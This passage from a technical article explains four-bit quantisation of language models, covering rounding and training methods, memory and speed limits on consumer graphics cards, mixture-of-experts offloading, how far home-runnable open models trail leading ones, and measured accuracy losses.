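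llama.cpp's quantising manual highly recommends an importance matrix, but the basic command for making a Q4_K_M file works without one. By default, the imatrix tool also treats the special markers that separate the turns of a chat as ordinary text. Two files labelled Q4_K_M can therefore differ in whether their makers used an importance matrix, and in whether the calibration text looked to the model like a conversation. Qwen's documentation suggests AWQ's scaling factors as another way to improve a GGUF file.

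### Rotations that spread outliers

Scaling is less effective when a program also rounds the activations. Dividing a large activation by s and multiplying its weights by s only moves the outlier from the activations to the weights, as *DFRot* (2024) points out. A rotation can spread the outlier over many channels instead. The program multiplies the activations x by a rotation matrix R and applies the reverse rotation to the weights, so the output stays the same: (WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx.

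For example, a rotation can turn four activations of 10, 0, 0 and 0 into 5, 5, 5 and 5. The vector keeps its length, but its largest value is halved and no longer stands out. The rotation is usually a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign, because there is a fast algorithm for multiplying by it.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used such rotations to store the weights, activations and attention cache of Llama 2 70B in four bits. Perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its score on tasks given without examples. *SpinQuant* (2024) learns suitable rotations from data. It merges two into the weights in advance and computes two others while the model runs. The usual home build gains less from rotation because it keeps its activations at 16 bits, and outliers are much milder among weights than among activations.

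### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods address particular weaknesses of GPTQ and AWQ. GPTQ treats equal errors in different elements of a layer's output as equally harmful. *GuidedQuant* (Kim, El Halabi and colleagues, 2025) instead takes into account how strongly each error affects the model's final predictions.

*ADMM-Q* (2026) replaces the single pass over the columns with repeated adjustment. The program first adjusts the weights freely to reduce the output error, then moves them step by step towards the available values. On Qwen3-8B with three-bit weights, this gave a perplexity of 10.06, compared with 12.85 for GPTQ. With four-bit weights and eight-bit activations, the improvement was smaller, from 9.29 to 8.68.

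In *AAAC*, IslamBouli and Jin (2026) change the sixteen values themselves. Each layer gets two learned sets of values, and each group of weights uses the set that gives the smaller activation-weighted error. The choice takes no extra space because the program stores it in an unused bit of the group's scale. The method takes 3 to 30 minutes on one graphics card and beat GPTQ and AWQ in their tests.

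Better rounding can improve four-bit, weight-only builds only slightly. In Lin and colleagues' test of Llama 2 7B, AWQ reached a perplexity of 5.60, compared with 5.47 for the original model, so even a perfect method could have improved on AWQ by only 0.13. Small models and builds that also round activations have more room for improvement. The best method also depends on the number format. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) concludes that GPTQ-style error correction suits the MXFP formats, but that plain round-to-nearest remains a strong competitor.

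### Training with rounded weights

All these methods start from a finished model. Quantisation-aware training, which Google used for its four-bit Gemma 4 files, instead continues training the model with rounded weights.

The training program keeps a high-precision copy of every weight. At each step it runs the model with rounded versions of these copies and measures how badly the model predicts the training text. It then computes the gradient, which indicates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts the high-precision copies to reduce it. When training ends, only the rounded values go into the published file.

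Rounding would normally make the gradient zero nearly everywhere, so training would never change the weights. As a weight rises gradually, its rounded value stays the same for a while and then jumps, so a tiny change in the weight almost always has no effect. The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator, which uses the rounded weights to compute the output but computes the gradient as if rounding had left the weights unchanged. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that has AI systems improve machine-learning methods, includes this rule as a baseline for them to beat.

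In the earlier example, the weight 0.06 is rounded and the model runs with 0.04. The boundary between rounding to 0.04 and to 0.09 is 0.065. If each training step raises the high-precision copy by 0.002, the first two steps do not change the model's output. The third raises the copy to 0.066, so the model then runs with 0.09.

A weight close to such a boundary can jump back and forth during training. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) measured the effect on gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's mixture-of-experts model. The 16-bit run ended with a loss (prediction error on text held back from training) of 3.3283, and the four-bit run ended at 3.3418. Adding a step that damps the jumping lowered the four-bit loss to 3.3350, closing half of the remaining gap to the 16-bit run.

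*SiLQ* (2025) trains the rounded model to reproduce the original model's probabilities for the next token, which carry more information than the single token that follows in the text. It also adjusts the step sizes during training instead of fixing them in advance.

Training a model in 4-bit precision can produce better results than rounding a finished one, but it takes far more computation. *Quartet* (2025) trained a seven-billion-weight model in MXFP4 and reached a perplexity 0.42 lower than rounding a finished model with QuaRot and GPTQ. The training experiments took around 6,000 hours of computation on data-centre chips. Much of that would have been necessary to train a model at any precision, but a volunteer compressing someone else's model can't train on that scale.

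### QLoRA

QLoRA, the method for which Dettmers and colleagues developed NF4, also trains a model whose weights are in four bits, but it keeps those weights fixed and trains only a small adapter added to each layer. The adapter consists of two narrow matrices, A and B, and the layer computes Ŵx + BAx. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter of width 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the layer's 16.8 million weights. The gradient passes through the frozen layers to reach the adapters, but training needs no straight-through estimator because the rounded weights are constants.

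Quantisation-aware training reduces the accuracy a model loses when its weights are rounded to four bits. QLoRA starts from a model that has already lost whatever accuracy the rounding removes, and teaches it something new using little memory. Dettmers and colleagues used it to train a 65-billion-weight model on a single 48 GB card, and training their best models took 24 hours. This makes retraining a large open-weight model affordable for people who could never have trained one from scratch.

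*A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that QLoRA expands the model's four-bit weights to 16 bits before merging the adapter into them, and so loses the memory saving. A variant called QA-LoRA produces adapters that can merge with the four-bit weights directly.

### Models released in four bits

In 2023 Lin and colleagues considered quantisation-aware training too expensive for large language models. Since then, some developers have included it in their own training and released the four-bit model as the official version.

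According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI post-trained the gpt-oss models with their expert layers in MXFP4. Post-training is the stage that turns a base model into a chat model. The expert layers hold about 91% of the weights in the smaller model and 98% in the larger one. The other weights keep a higher precision, so the files average about 5.3 bits per weight for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger. The smaller model can run in 16 GB of memory.

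Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights and reasons at length before it answers. Moonshot explains on Kimi's website that rounding often causes substantial losses in models that generate such long outputs, so it used quantisation-aware training during post-training, with the expert layers in INT4. It reports all its benchmark results at that precision. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* gives the file size as 594 GB, compared with a terabyte for the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct. The reduction is less than half because the earlier model already used only eight bits per weight. The programmer Simon Willison cites a developer who ran the model in its original format on two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each, at about 15 tokens per second.

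In January 2026, LMSYS (2026) announced that it had reproduced this kind of INT4 training in slime, a reinforcement learning framework, so other developers no longer have to work out the method themselves. The official release of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also partly in four bits.

The developer's published results for these models apply to the same weights that people download. Safety training is part of post-training, so the models probably also learned to refuse with the rounding already in place. The developer's scores for Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, apply only to the 16-bit original.

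The disadvantage for researchers is that there may be no 16-bit original to compare with. Google also offers Gemma 4 in higher precision, so anyone can measure what the four-bit version loses. Moonshot published only INT4 results for Kimi K2 Thinking, so readers can't tell how well the same training would have worked at 16 bits. A 16-bit conversion of gpt-oss can't serve as an original either, because its expert layers contain the same MXFP4 values in a larger file. Converting those layers to Q4_K rounds them a second time, which produces values that weren't used in training.

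## What fits on a consumer graphics card, and how capable it is

A model runs at full speed on a graphics card only if the card's memory has room for the weights, the attention cache and some working space for intermediate results and the graphics software. The size of the weights is easy to calculate:

weights in GB = billions of parameters × bits per weight / 8

At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB. At 4.5 bits, a common average for four-bit formats, they take up 4.5 GB. The weights of a model with 32 billion parameters take up 64 GB at 16 bits and 18 GB at 4.5 bits. The table shows how much memory the weights leave free on gaming cards of three common memory sizes.

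| Model | Weights | 12 GB card | 24 GB card | 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, 16 bits | 16 GB | too large | 8 GB left | 16 GB left |
| 8 billion, 4.5 bits | 4.5 GB | 7.5 GB left | 19.5 GB left | 27.5 GB left |
| 32 billion, 16 bits | 64 GB | too large | too large | too large |
| 32 billion, 4.5 bits | 18 GB | too large | 6 GB left | 14 GB left |

The choice of 4-bit build matters when memory is tight. A Q4_K_M file averages closer to 4.9 bits per weight, so the larger model would take up 19.6 GB and leave only 4.4 GB free on a 24 GB card.

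### The attention cache

For every token in the conversation, each layer of the model keeps two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which later tokens use to look back at it. The size of the cache is therefore:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 is for the key and the value. Heads are parallel units within an attention layer, and in most recent models several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64 layers and 64 heads but only 8 key-value heads, with 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, about a quarter of a megabyte.

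A conversation of 32,768 tokens, roughly 25,000 English words, needs 8.6 GB of cache. With 18 GB of weights, the total is 26.6 GB, which is too much for a 24 GB card but fits on a 32 GB one. Storing the cache in eight bits halves it to 4.3 GB and reduces the total to 22.3 GB, which a 24 GB card can just hold along with the working space.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, made a similar calculation in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025). It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, 6.6 GiB for an eight-bit cache of about 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB of overhead. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.) On these assumptions, the largest model that fits has about 27 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 (24 GB) and 40 billion on an RTX 5090 (32 GB).

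These limits are probably too low for short conversations. Qwen3-32B needs only 1 GiB of cache for the same number of tokens. Epoch also counted the RTX 4090's memory as 22.4 GiB, but Local Model Watch describes a test that shows 24.0 GiB. With both corrections, the card could hold a model of about 42 billion parameters.

Newer designs need even less cache. Some replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of an entry for every token. In *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models*, McNulty and Copeland (2026) describe how their software company runs one such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at 4.5 bits on an RTX 5090 with room for 262,144 tokens. If the model needed as much cache per token as Qwen3-32B, even an eight-bit cache of that length would take 34 GB, more than the card's total memory.

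### Why memory bandwidth limits speed

A model has to read its weights again for every token it generates, so its speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read per second. Dividing one by the other gives a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / bytes read per token

Helix's *SGLang vs DwarfStar vs vLLM+DSpark* lists the memory bandwidth of the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card as 1.8 TB/s, and the RTX 5090's memory is equally fast. On either card, an 18 GB model can therefore generate at most 100 tokens per second, and a 4.5 GB model at most 400. The 16-bit version of the larger model would reach at most 28, if it fit in memory. Four-bit storage makes the weights about 3.6 times smaller and raises the maximum speed by the same factor.

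The model must also read the cache, so replies slow down as a conversation gets longer and the cache grows. An 8.6 GB cache lowers the ceiling for the 18 GB model from 100 tokens per second to 68.

Actual speeds are usually well below the ceiling. Zeng and colleagues ran GLM-130B on four RTX 3090 cards, which can together read about 3.7 TB/s. With 70 GB of weights, the cards could generate at most 53 tokens per second, but they generated about 16, partly because they had to exchange results with one another.

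Speculative decoding can exceed the ceiling on generation speed by producing several tokens each time the weights are read. As Helix explains, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. When most of the guesses are right, generation becomes several times faster.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through every weight. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts. A component called the gate chooses a few experts for each token, and the layer combines their outputs. According to *Activation-Aware Balancing of Fused CPU and GPU Expert Execution* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts per layer and Kimi K2 has 384, and both use eight for each token.

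Faisal reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B also uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token, plus one that processes every token. At 4.5 bits per weight, its 35 billion main parameters take up 19.7 GB, but the computer reads only the 3.8 billion active ones, or 2.1 GB, for each token. The computer needs access to all the experts, but they don't all have to be in the fastest memory.

Most of the experts can therefore stay in the computer's main memory, which is called offloading. The graphics card can fetch the experts it needs over the PCIe connection, or the main processor can do their arithmetic. *MELINOE* (2026), a study of offloading, lists the connection's bandwidth as 32 GB/s for PCIe 4.0 and 64 GB/s for PCIe 5.0. Two channels of DDR5-5600, a common desktop memory, give the processor about 90 GB/s. The table applies the speed formula to each case, ignoring the cache.

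| Where the weights are | Bandwidth | Dense 32-billion model (18 GB per token) | Qwen4-35B-A3B (2.1 GB per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090's own memory | 1,800 GB/s | 100 tokens/s | 840 tokens/s |
| Main memory, processor does the work | 90 GB/s | 5 tokens/s | 42 tokens/s |
| Main memory, sent over PCIe 5.0 | 64 GB/s | 3.6 tokens/s | 30 tokens/s |
| Main memory, sent over PCIe 4.0 | 32 GB/s | 1.8 tokens/s | 15 tokens/s |

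A dense model in main memory is too slow for most conversations, but a mixture-of-experts model of about the same size could still generate text faster than most people read. In practice, offloading software keeps the attention layers on the card, because every token passes through them, and leaves only experts in main memory. The table also shows that having the processor do the experts' arithmetic is faster than sending their weights to the card.

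When the model reads a prompt, each transfer of weights to the card can be used to process hundreds of tokens at once. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes a program that sends each layer's experts to a 15-year-old card while it reads the prompt, then has the main processor generate the reply using four-bit experts in main memory. *Activation-Aware Balancing of Fused CPU and GPU Expert Execution* describes a scheduler that decides at each generation step which experts to run on the processor and which on the card. Each decision takes 0.1 to 0.17 milliseconds.

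Reading less data per token raises speed, but less than proportionally. McNulty and Copeland compare two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B. The first is a mixture of experts that fits entirely on the card and has 3 billion active parameters, so it reads about 1.7 GB per token at 4.5 bits. The second is a dense model that they run at eight bits, and it reads about 27 GB per token, roughly sixteen times as much. The mixture of experts is more than twice as fast. They report that it generates 200 to 250 tokens per second on their setup, far below the roughly 1,000 that the formula allows. They use it for everyday work but prefer the dense model for planning, multi-step reasoning and long sessions.

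### Three models from late 2026

Qwen4-35B-A3B is the easiest of the three to run. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) gives its memory requirement as 18 GB. That is 4.1 bits for each of the 35 billion main parameters, so the figure probably excludes the 20.5 billion parameters in the model's lookup table for short word sequences. The article also reports that it scored 25 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Qwen3.8-27B scored 20, the much larger Mistral Large 4 scored 26 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 28. Qwen4-35B-A3B got its score at the highest reasoning setting, which uses more time and cache because the model writes at length before answering.

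Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from August 2026, has 125 billion main parameters, of which 6 billion are active for each token. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, tried two of Unsloth's most compressed builds, at 72.5 GB and 78.9 GB, on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer with 128 GB of shared memory. Both files are much bigger than the 39 GB that the main parameters take up at 2.5 bits per weight. A 39 GB model should fit easily on a computer with a 12 GB card and 64 GB of main memory.

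Much of the extra size comes from another lookup table. *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF*, a download page that reproduces Qwen's description of the model, lists 51 billion parameters for the table and 4 billion for predicting several tokens at once. These bring the total to 180 billion, so the 78.9 GB file averages 3.5 bits per parameter.

A 12 GB card and 64 GB of main memory add up to 76 GB. The larger file exceeds that, and the smaller one leaves less than 4 GB for the cache and the operating system. The program can instead leave the table on the computer's solid-state drive. The table has about 20 million entries of 2,560 numbers each, and the model needs only a few entries, or kilobytes of data, per token. Even at four bits per number, the table would take up about 26 GB of the file, so moving it to the drive would make either build fit. Rounding to two or three bits reduces accuracy more than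 rounding to four, so fitting the model into memory this way makes it less accurate.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is far larger. DeepSeek (2026) describes it as a mixture of experts with 552 billion parameters, which uses 8 billion of them for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for serving models, counts another 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, which brings the total to 748 billion. The guide breaks the official 511 GB release down as follows:

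| Part of the model | Size |
|---|---|
| Experts, in four bits | 259.5 GiB |
| Lookup tables, in eight bits | 183.1 GiB |
| Scales | 21.9 GiB |
| Attention and other layers, in eight bits | 6.9 GiB |
| Token table and output layer, mostly in 16 bits | 3.9 GiB |

vLLM recommends at least 614 GB of graphics memory, which means a server with several data-centre chips. But the last two rows, which hold nearly everything that every token uses, come to less than 11 GiB. Axel Labs, the company that ran the model with one RTX 4090, used 22.7 GiB of the card's memory and kept 468 GiB of data in main memory.

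The speed formula gives a rough estimate for that machine. Each output token uses 6 of the 384 experts in each layer, or about 8.5 billion parameters across the whole model, which take up 4.5 GB with their scales. The server processor in the test, an AMD EPYC 9534, can read main memory at up to about 460 GB/s, five times as fast as a typical desktop, so reading the experts takes about 10 milliseconds per token. The card needs another 7 to 9 milliseconds to read its share. Together, these times allow 50 to 60 tokens per second.

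Local Model Watch reports 42.8 tokens per second on 18 short writing and coding requests, and 78.8 while the model wrote the code for a long animated drawing. The second figure is above the estimated ceiling, most likely because the software used the model's included draft component, which proposes five tokens at a time. The model took 197 seconds to read a log of about 128,000 tokens before it began to answer, but it then found all three values it had to look for.

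Of the parts that mattered in this test, only the graphics card was consumer hardware. Ordinary desktop computers take at most about 256 GB of main memory, half what the model needs, and read it much more slowly. Axel Labs published the prompt, the output and the timings but not its software, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

### How far home models trail the best ones

In its August 2025 study, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for models that run on a single top gaming card to match the performance of the best AI models. It collected scores for leading open-weight models within its size limits and for the best models of any kind, fitted a trend line to each group, and measured the average time gap between the lines.

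| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam) | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena (votes between pairs of answers) | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0 32B, an open-weight model from LG small enough to run on an RTX 5090 at four bits, scored 74% in July 2025. Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so these models may lag somewhat further behind in everyday use.

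Epoch used four-bit sizes only to decide which models would fit on a card. It took the scores from Artificial Analysis, its own tests and the developers, and did not test four-bit copies itself. Its estimate therefore combines the memory needs of four-bit copies with scores mostly measured on the original models. One exception is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in four-bit form.

The accuracy that four-bit copies lose to rounding probably adds little to the lag, unless they lose many points. The best score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 31% in June 2023 to 87% in July 2025, or about two points a month. A copy that scores one point lower than its original therefore falls roughly two more weeks behind.

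Answer length could matter more. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, and Epoch estimates that it would then need to allow about 15 GiB for the cache. Under Epoch's assumptions, this would reduce the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion, which would exclude EXAONE 4.0 32B. Models with smaller caches than Epoch assumed avoid much of this problem.

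Epoch AI's publication list *Open-weight models* has no newer estimate for consumer hardware, but scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 allow a rough update. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 144.9 in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 142.0 in February 2025, and OpenAI's o3 147.3 that April. The best models therefore passed the Qwen model's level 10 to 12 months before its release.

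Its successor, the hosted model qwen3.6-flash, which Alibaba Cloud identifies as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did little better. It scored 145.2 in April 2026, still below o3 a year after o3's release, which suggests a lag of 12 to 14 months. The margins of error on all these scores overlap, and the figures cover only one family of models and come from hosted versions, not four-bit copies. They also use a different scale from the 2025 study, so they don't show that the lag has grown. But they make the upper end of Epoch's range look more realistic than the lower end.

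### The lag of open models of any size

Open-weight models that are too big for a gaming card trail the best closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) by less than home-sized models do. In the same May 2026 analysis, Epoch found an average lag of four months since the start of the year. For each day, it took the best open model available and counted back to the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. A stricter test, which requires the open model to score higher, gives six months. That is the fairer figure to compare with the 10 to 14 months estimated for Qwen's home-sized models, because that estimate also compares scores directly.

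In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of three months, using data since January 2023. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similarly short delay on Artificial Analysis's index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, level with a GPT-5.4 model from 3.4 months earlier. But by then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. An open model can therefore match an older model after a short delay and still be far behind the current leader.

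In mid-2026, open models trailed closed ones by roughly eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, and by four to six months on public ones. Developers of open models may tune them more heavily for public tests, or fail to remove test questions from the training data. Some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers, whose faulty settings can lower the scores. Epoch acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that closed developers don't always release their best models, so its four-month figure may be too low.

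The lag also varies by skill. An October 2026 entry in Epoch's list of publications puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Defenders have that long before such abilities become available as downloadable weights. In September, Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

Offloading makes the distinction between home-sized models and other open models less clear. Epoch counted only models that fit entirely in a card's memory, and expected that offloading or coarser rounding would modestly reduce the lag but also reduce speed or quality. With enough main memory, the owner of a single gaming card can run DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in its official form, with no loss from further rounding. For that owner, the lag of open models of any size is a better guide than the lag of models that fit on the card.

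## How much accuracy is lost

Developers usually publish scores for the 16-bit original of an open-weight model. To measure how much accuracy a 4-bit copy loses, researchers run both on the same tests. The loss is often about 1%, but it varies with the model's size, the task and the quantisation method.

### Perplexity, benchmark scores and recovery

Perplexity depends on the probability p that a model gives to each token that actually comes next in a text of n tokens:

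- loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p
- perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. When AWQ raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 5.47 to 5.60, the typical probability of the right token fell by about 2%. Perplexity is a precise measure because every token counts. But most tokens are easy to predict, so a quantised model that makes errors only at a few decisive points, such as a digit in a calculation, can have nearly the same perplexity as the original.

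A benchmark score is the share of questions or tasks that a model gets right. It is closer to what users care about but noisier. If a model answers half of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of five percentage points. The score can also stay the same while individual answers change.

Recovery is the quantised copy's score as a percentage of the original's. It makes different tests comparable but can hide a large rise in errors. If a score falls from 98% to 96%, recovery is 98%, yet the error rate has doubled from 2% to 4%. Recovery is also misleading when the original scores poorly. On GPQA's science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.7 after an adjustment for guessing and an eight-bit copy scored 5.7, a recovery of 156%, though rounding surely didn't make the model that much better at science.

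### Llama 3.1 at three sizes

Kurtić and colleagues (ACL 2025) ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 chat models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. They made the four-bit copies with GPTQ. The table gives the original model's score, then the copy's.

| Test | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier academic set | 74.1 → 73.1 | 84.4 → 84.0 | 86.8 → 86.8 |
| Recovery | 98.7% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
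| Harder academic set | 27.6 → 26.5 | 41.7 → 40.6 | 48.7 → 48.2 |
| Recovery | 96.1% | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| Chat (Arena-Hard) | 25.8 → 24.0 | 57.0 → 57.0 | 67.4 → 66.5 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 67.3 → 67.1 | 79.7 → 80.5 | 86.8 → 85.1 |
| Coding, stricter checks (HumanEval+) | 60.7 → 59.1 | 74.8 → 74.2 | 80.1 → 78.9 |
| Long context (RULER) | 82.8 → 81.1 | 83.3 → 82.2 | not run |

The easier set includes MMLU, school mathematics and common-sense questions. The harder set includes GPQA, competition mathematics and a test of following exact instructions, and its scoring subtracts what a model would get by guessing. Because Kurtić and colleagues tuned their quantisation settings on the easier set and then checked them on the harder set, the harder set is a better guide to what users can expect on new tasks.

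In Arena-Hard, another language model judges the answers to 500 complex requests. The differences there are within the margins of error of two to three points either way. (In one of the paper's tables, the four-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter model is listed at 56.3, but its individual runs average 57.0. Its score appears to have been swapped with an eight-bit copy's.) Copies in an eight-bit floating-point format did slightly better overall, with recoveries between 99.3% and 101.2% on the two academic sets, but they need nearly twice the memory.

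These are good results for carefully made copies of one model family. They don't cover GGUF files made with llama.cpp's own methods.

### Small models and faulty copies

In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) tested 12 chat models with 1 to 405 billion weights on 13 datasets. They used GPTQ, AWQ and two methods that round both weights and activations to eight bits. The table shows their four-bit results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval, the instruction-following test. They made GPTQ copies with several tools, and for the models with 8 and 70 billion weights, the table gives results for the copies made with AutoGPTQ.

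| Model | GSM8K: original | GPTQ | AWQ | IFEval: original | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4 | 8.0 | 18.0 | 41.6 | 25.6 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.5 | 60.2 | 61.4 | 53.6 | 52.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 50.1 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 75.5 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.8 | 94.2 | 94.8 | 76.2 | 72.9 | 47.5 |

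The smallest model lost three-quarters of its GSM8K score when quantised to four bits with GPTQ and nearly half with AWQ, but it lost nothing at eight bits. The four-bit losses were already far smaller at three billion weights.

The largest model's AWQ copy lost 29 points on IFEval but hardly anything on most other tests. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because Lee and colleagues did not test the original 405-billion-parameter model, which would have taken too long. But their GPTQ copy lost only 3 points against the same baseline, and the GPTQ copy made by Kurtić and colleagues scored slightly above its original on IFEval, so the most likely explanation is a fault in that one AWQ copy. Someone who downloaded such a file would get a model that answers exam questions well but often fails to follow instructions.

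Lee and colleagues name hallucination detection as another weakness, measured with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Losses were mostly under 2 points, with a maximum of 3.6 for one copy of Llama 3.1 8B. When GPT-4 graded open conversations, four-bit copies lost most in coding and science but gained about one point out of ten in reasoning. The gain is probably not real, because a manual check showed that GPT-4 preferred the copies' shorter answers and sometimes accepted wrong ones.

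### The disagreement over AWQ and GPTQ

Lee and colleagues conclude that AWQ consistently beats GPTQ. But Kurtić and colleagues found that AWQ led by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on academic tests, and that GPTQ did better on chat and coding. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GPTQ led by an average of 2.9 points on chat and coding, and it scored 67.1 on HumanEval against AWQ's 63.0.

Kurtić and colleagues blame the earlier result on poor settings for GPTQ. They clipped the largest weights where this reduced the squared rounding error, whereas earlier comparisons widened the quantisation range to include those weights. They also replaced the usual web text with higher-quality calibration data. Dan Alistarh co-wrote both this study and the GPTQ paper, so the team had a reason to look for better settings.

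Lee and colleagues' figures support the view that settings matter. On the easier academic set, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 68.0 with one tool's GPTQ, 66.9 with another's, and 67.4 with AWQ. AWQ also scored between the two GPTQ copies on the harder set, so the choice of tool mattered more than the choice of method. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared both methods on four reasoning models and found that, at four bits, each did better on two. They still recommend AWQ, partly because it is quicker to apply.

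### A larger model in four bits or a smaller one in sixteen

For a fixed amount of memory, a large model at low precision usually scores higher than a small one at high precision. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 13B in four bits (6.5 GB) averaged 57.8 on the easier academic set with AWQ, while the 16-bit Llama 2 7B (14 GB) averaged 53.1. Llama 3.2 3B in four bits (1.5 GB) scored 59.8, twelve points more than the 16-bit 1B model (2 GB). These sizes leave out the scales, but the larger model would still take less memory with them included.

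*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as a database or a program that runs code. On a single 24 GB card, a four-bit model with nine billion weights completed 80.0% of the tasks using about 6.5 GB of memory, while the unquantised original completed 81.3%. The four-bit model was smaller, faster and more accurate than a 16-bit model with four billion weights.

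Lee and colleagues note two exceptions in the Llama 2 comparison, TruthfulQA and IFEval, and suggest that rounding can weaken a model's alignment and its ability to follow instructions. The IFEval result fits this explanation, since the original 13B model beat the 7B model but the four-bit copies of the 13B model did not. On TruthfulQA, the 13B model scored lower than the 7B model even at 16 bits, so that result doesn't fit the explanation.

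Mathematical reasoning is a more serious exception. In *Not All Bits Are Equal*, Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) compared about 1,700 combinations of model size, precision and reasoning length for the Qwen3 family, counting the memory used by the attention cache as well as the weights. On AIME25, a difficult mathematics competition, the eight-bit model with 8 billion weights (8.9 GB before the cache) scored higher than the four-bit model with 14 billion (9.3 GB), and the eight-bit 14-billion model (15.5 GB) scored higher than the four-bit 32-billion model (18.0 GB). But on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, four bits generally gave the best accuracy for the memory used. The researchers suggest that mathematics depends more on precise weights, and factual knowledge more on the number of weights.

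That explanation is plausible but untested, and the way they made their copies may explain part of the result. When Kurtić and colleagues rounded a different 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to four bits, it lost only one point on the 2024 edition of the same competition.

Very small models also do better with more than four bits. Kim and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights on AIME25. They found that going from eight bits to four freed memory for longer reasoning, but the longer reasoning didn't make up for the lost accuracy.

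Below four bits, the larger model's advantage shrinks. Liu and colleagues report that 32-billion-parameter models in three bits, at about 14.5 GB, beat a 16-bit 7-billion model of the same file size by around 17 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. But a 14-billion model in eight bits, which needs about 15 GB, is a better use of that memory. In their results, its eight-bit versions averaged 70.6 to 72.9 over five benchmarks, depending on the method, while the three-bit 32-billion models averaged 69.7 and 71.3.

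Going from four bits to two can reduce accuracy without saving memory. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) compares two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B on 40 competition problems. The four-bit copy scored 65% and the nominally two-bit copy scored 50%. The nominally two-bit copy took an average of 7.23 bits per weight because it stored separate tables of values for each expert.

Models trained for low precision can outperform a 16-bit model that takes up about the same memory. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) compares three models that each need about 7.8 GB: one with 4 billion weights in 16 bits, one with 12 billion in four bits and one with 31 billion in one bit. Both low-bit models beat the 16-bit one on every benchmark, and the one-bit model did best on most. These results are weak evidence of how well a finished model performs when a volunteer rounds it to one or two bits after training.

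### Long reasoning

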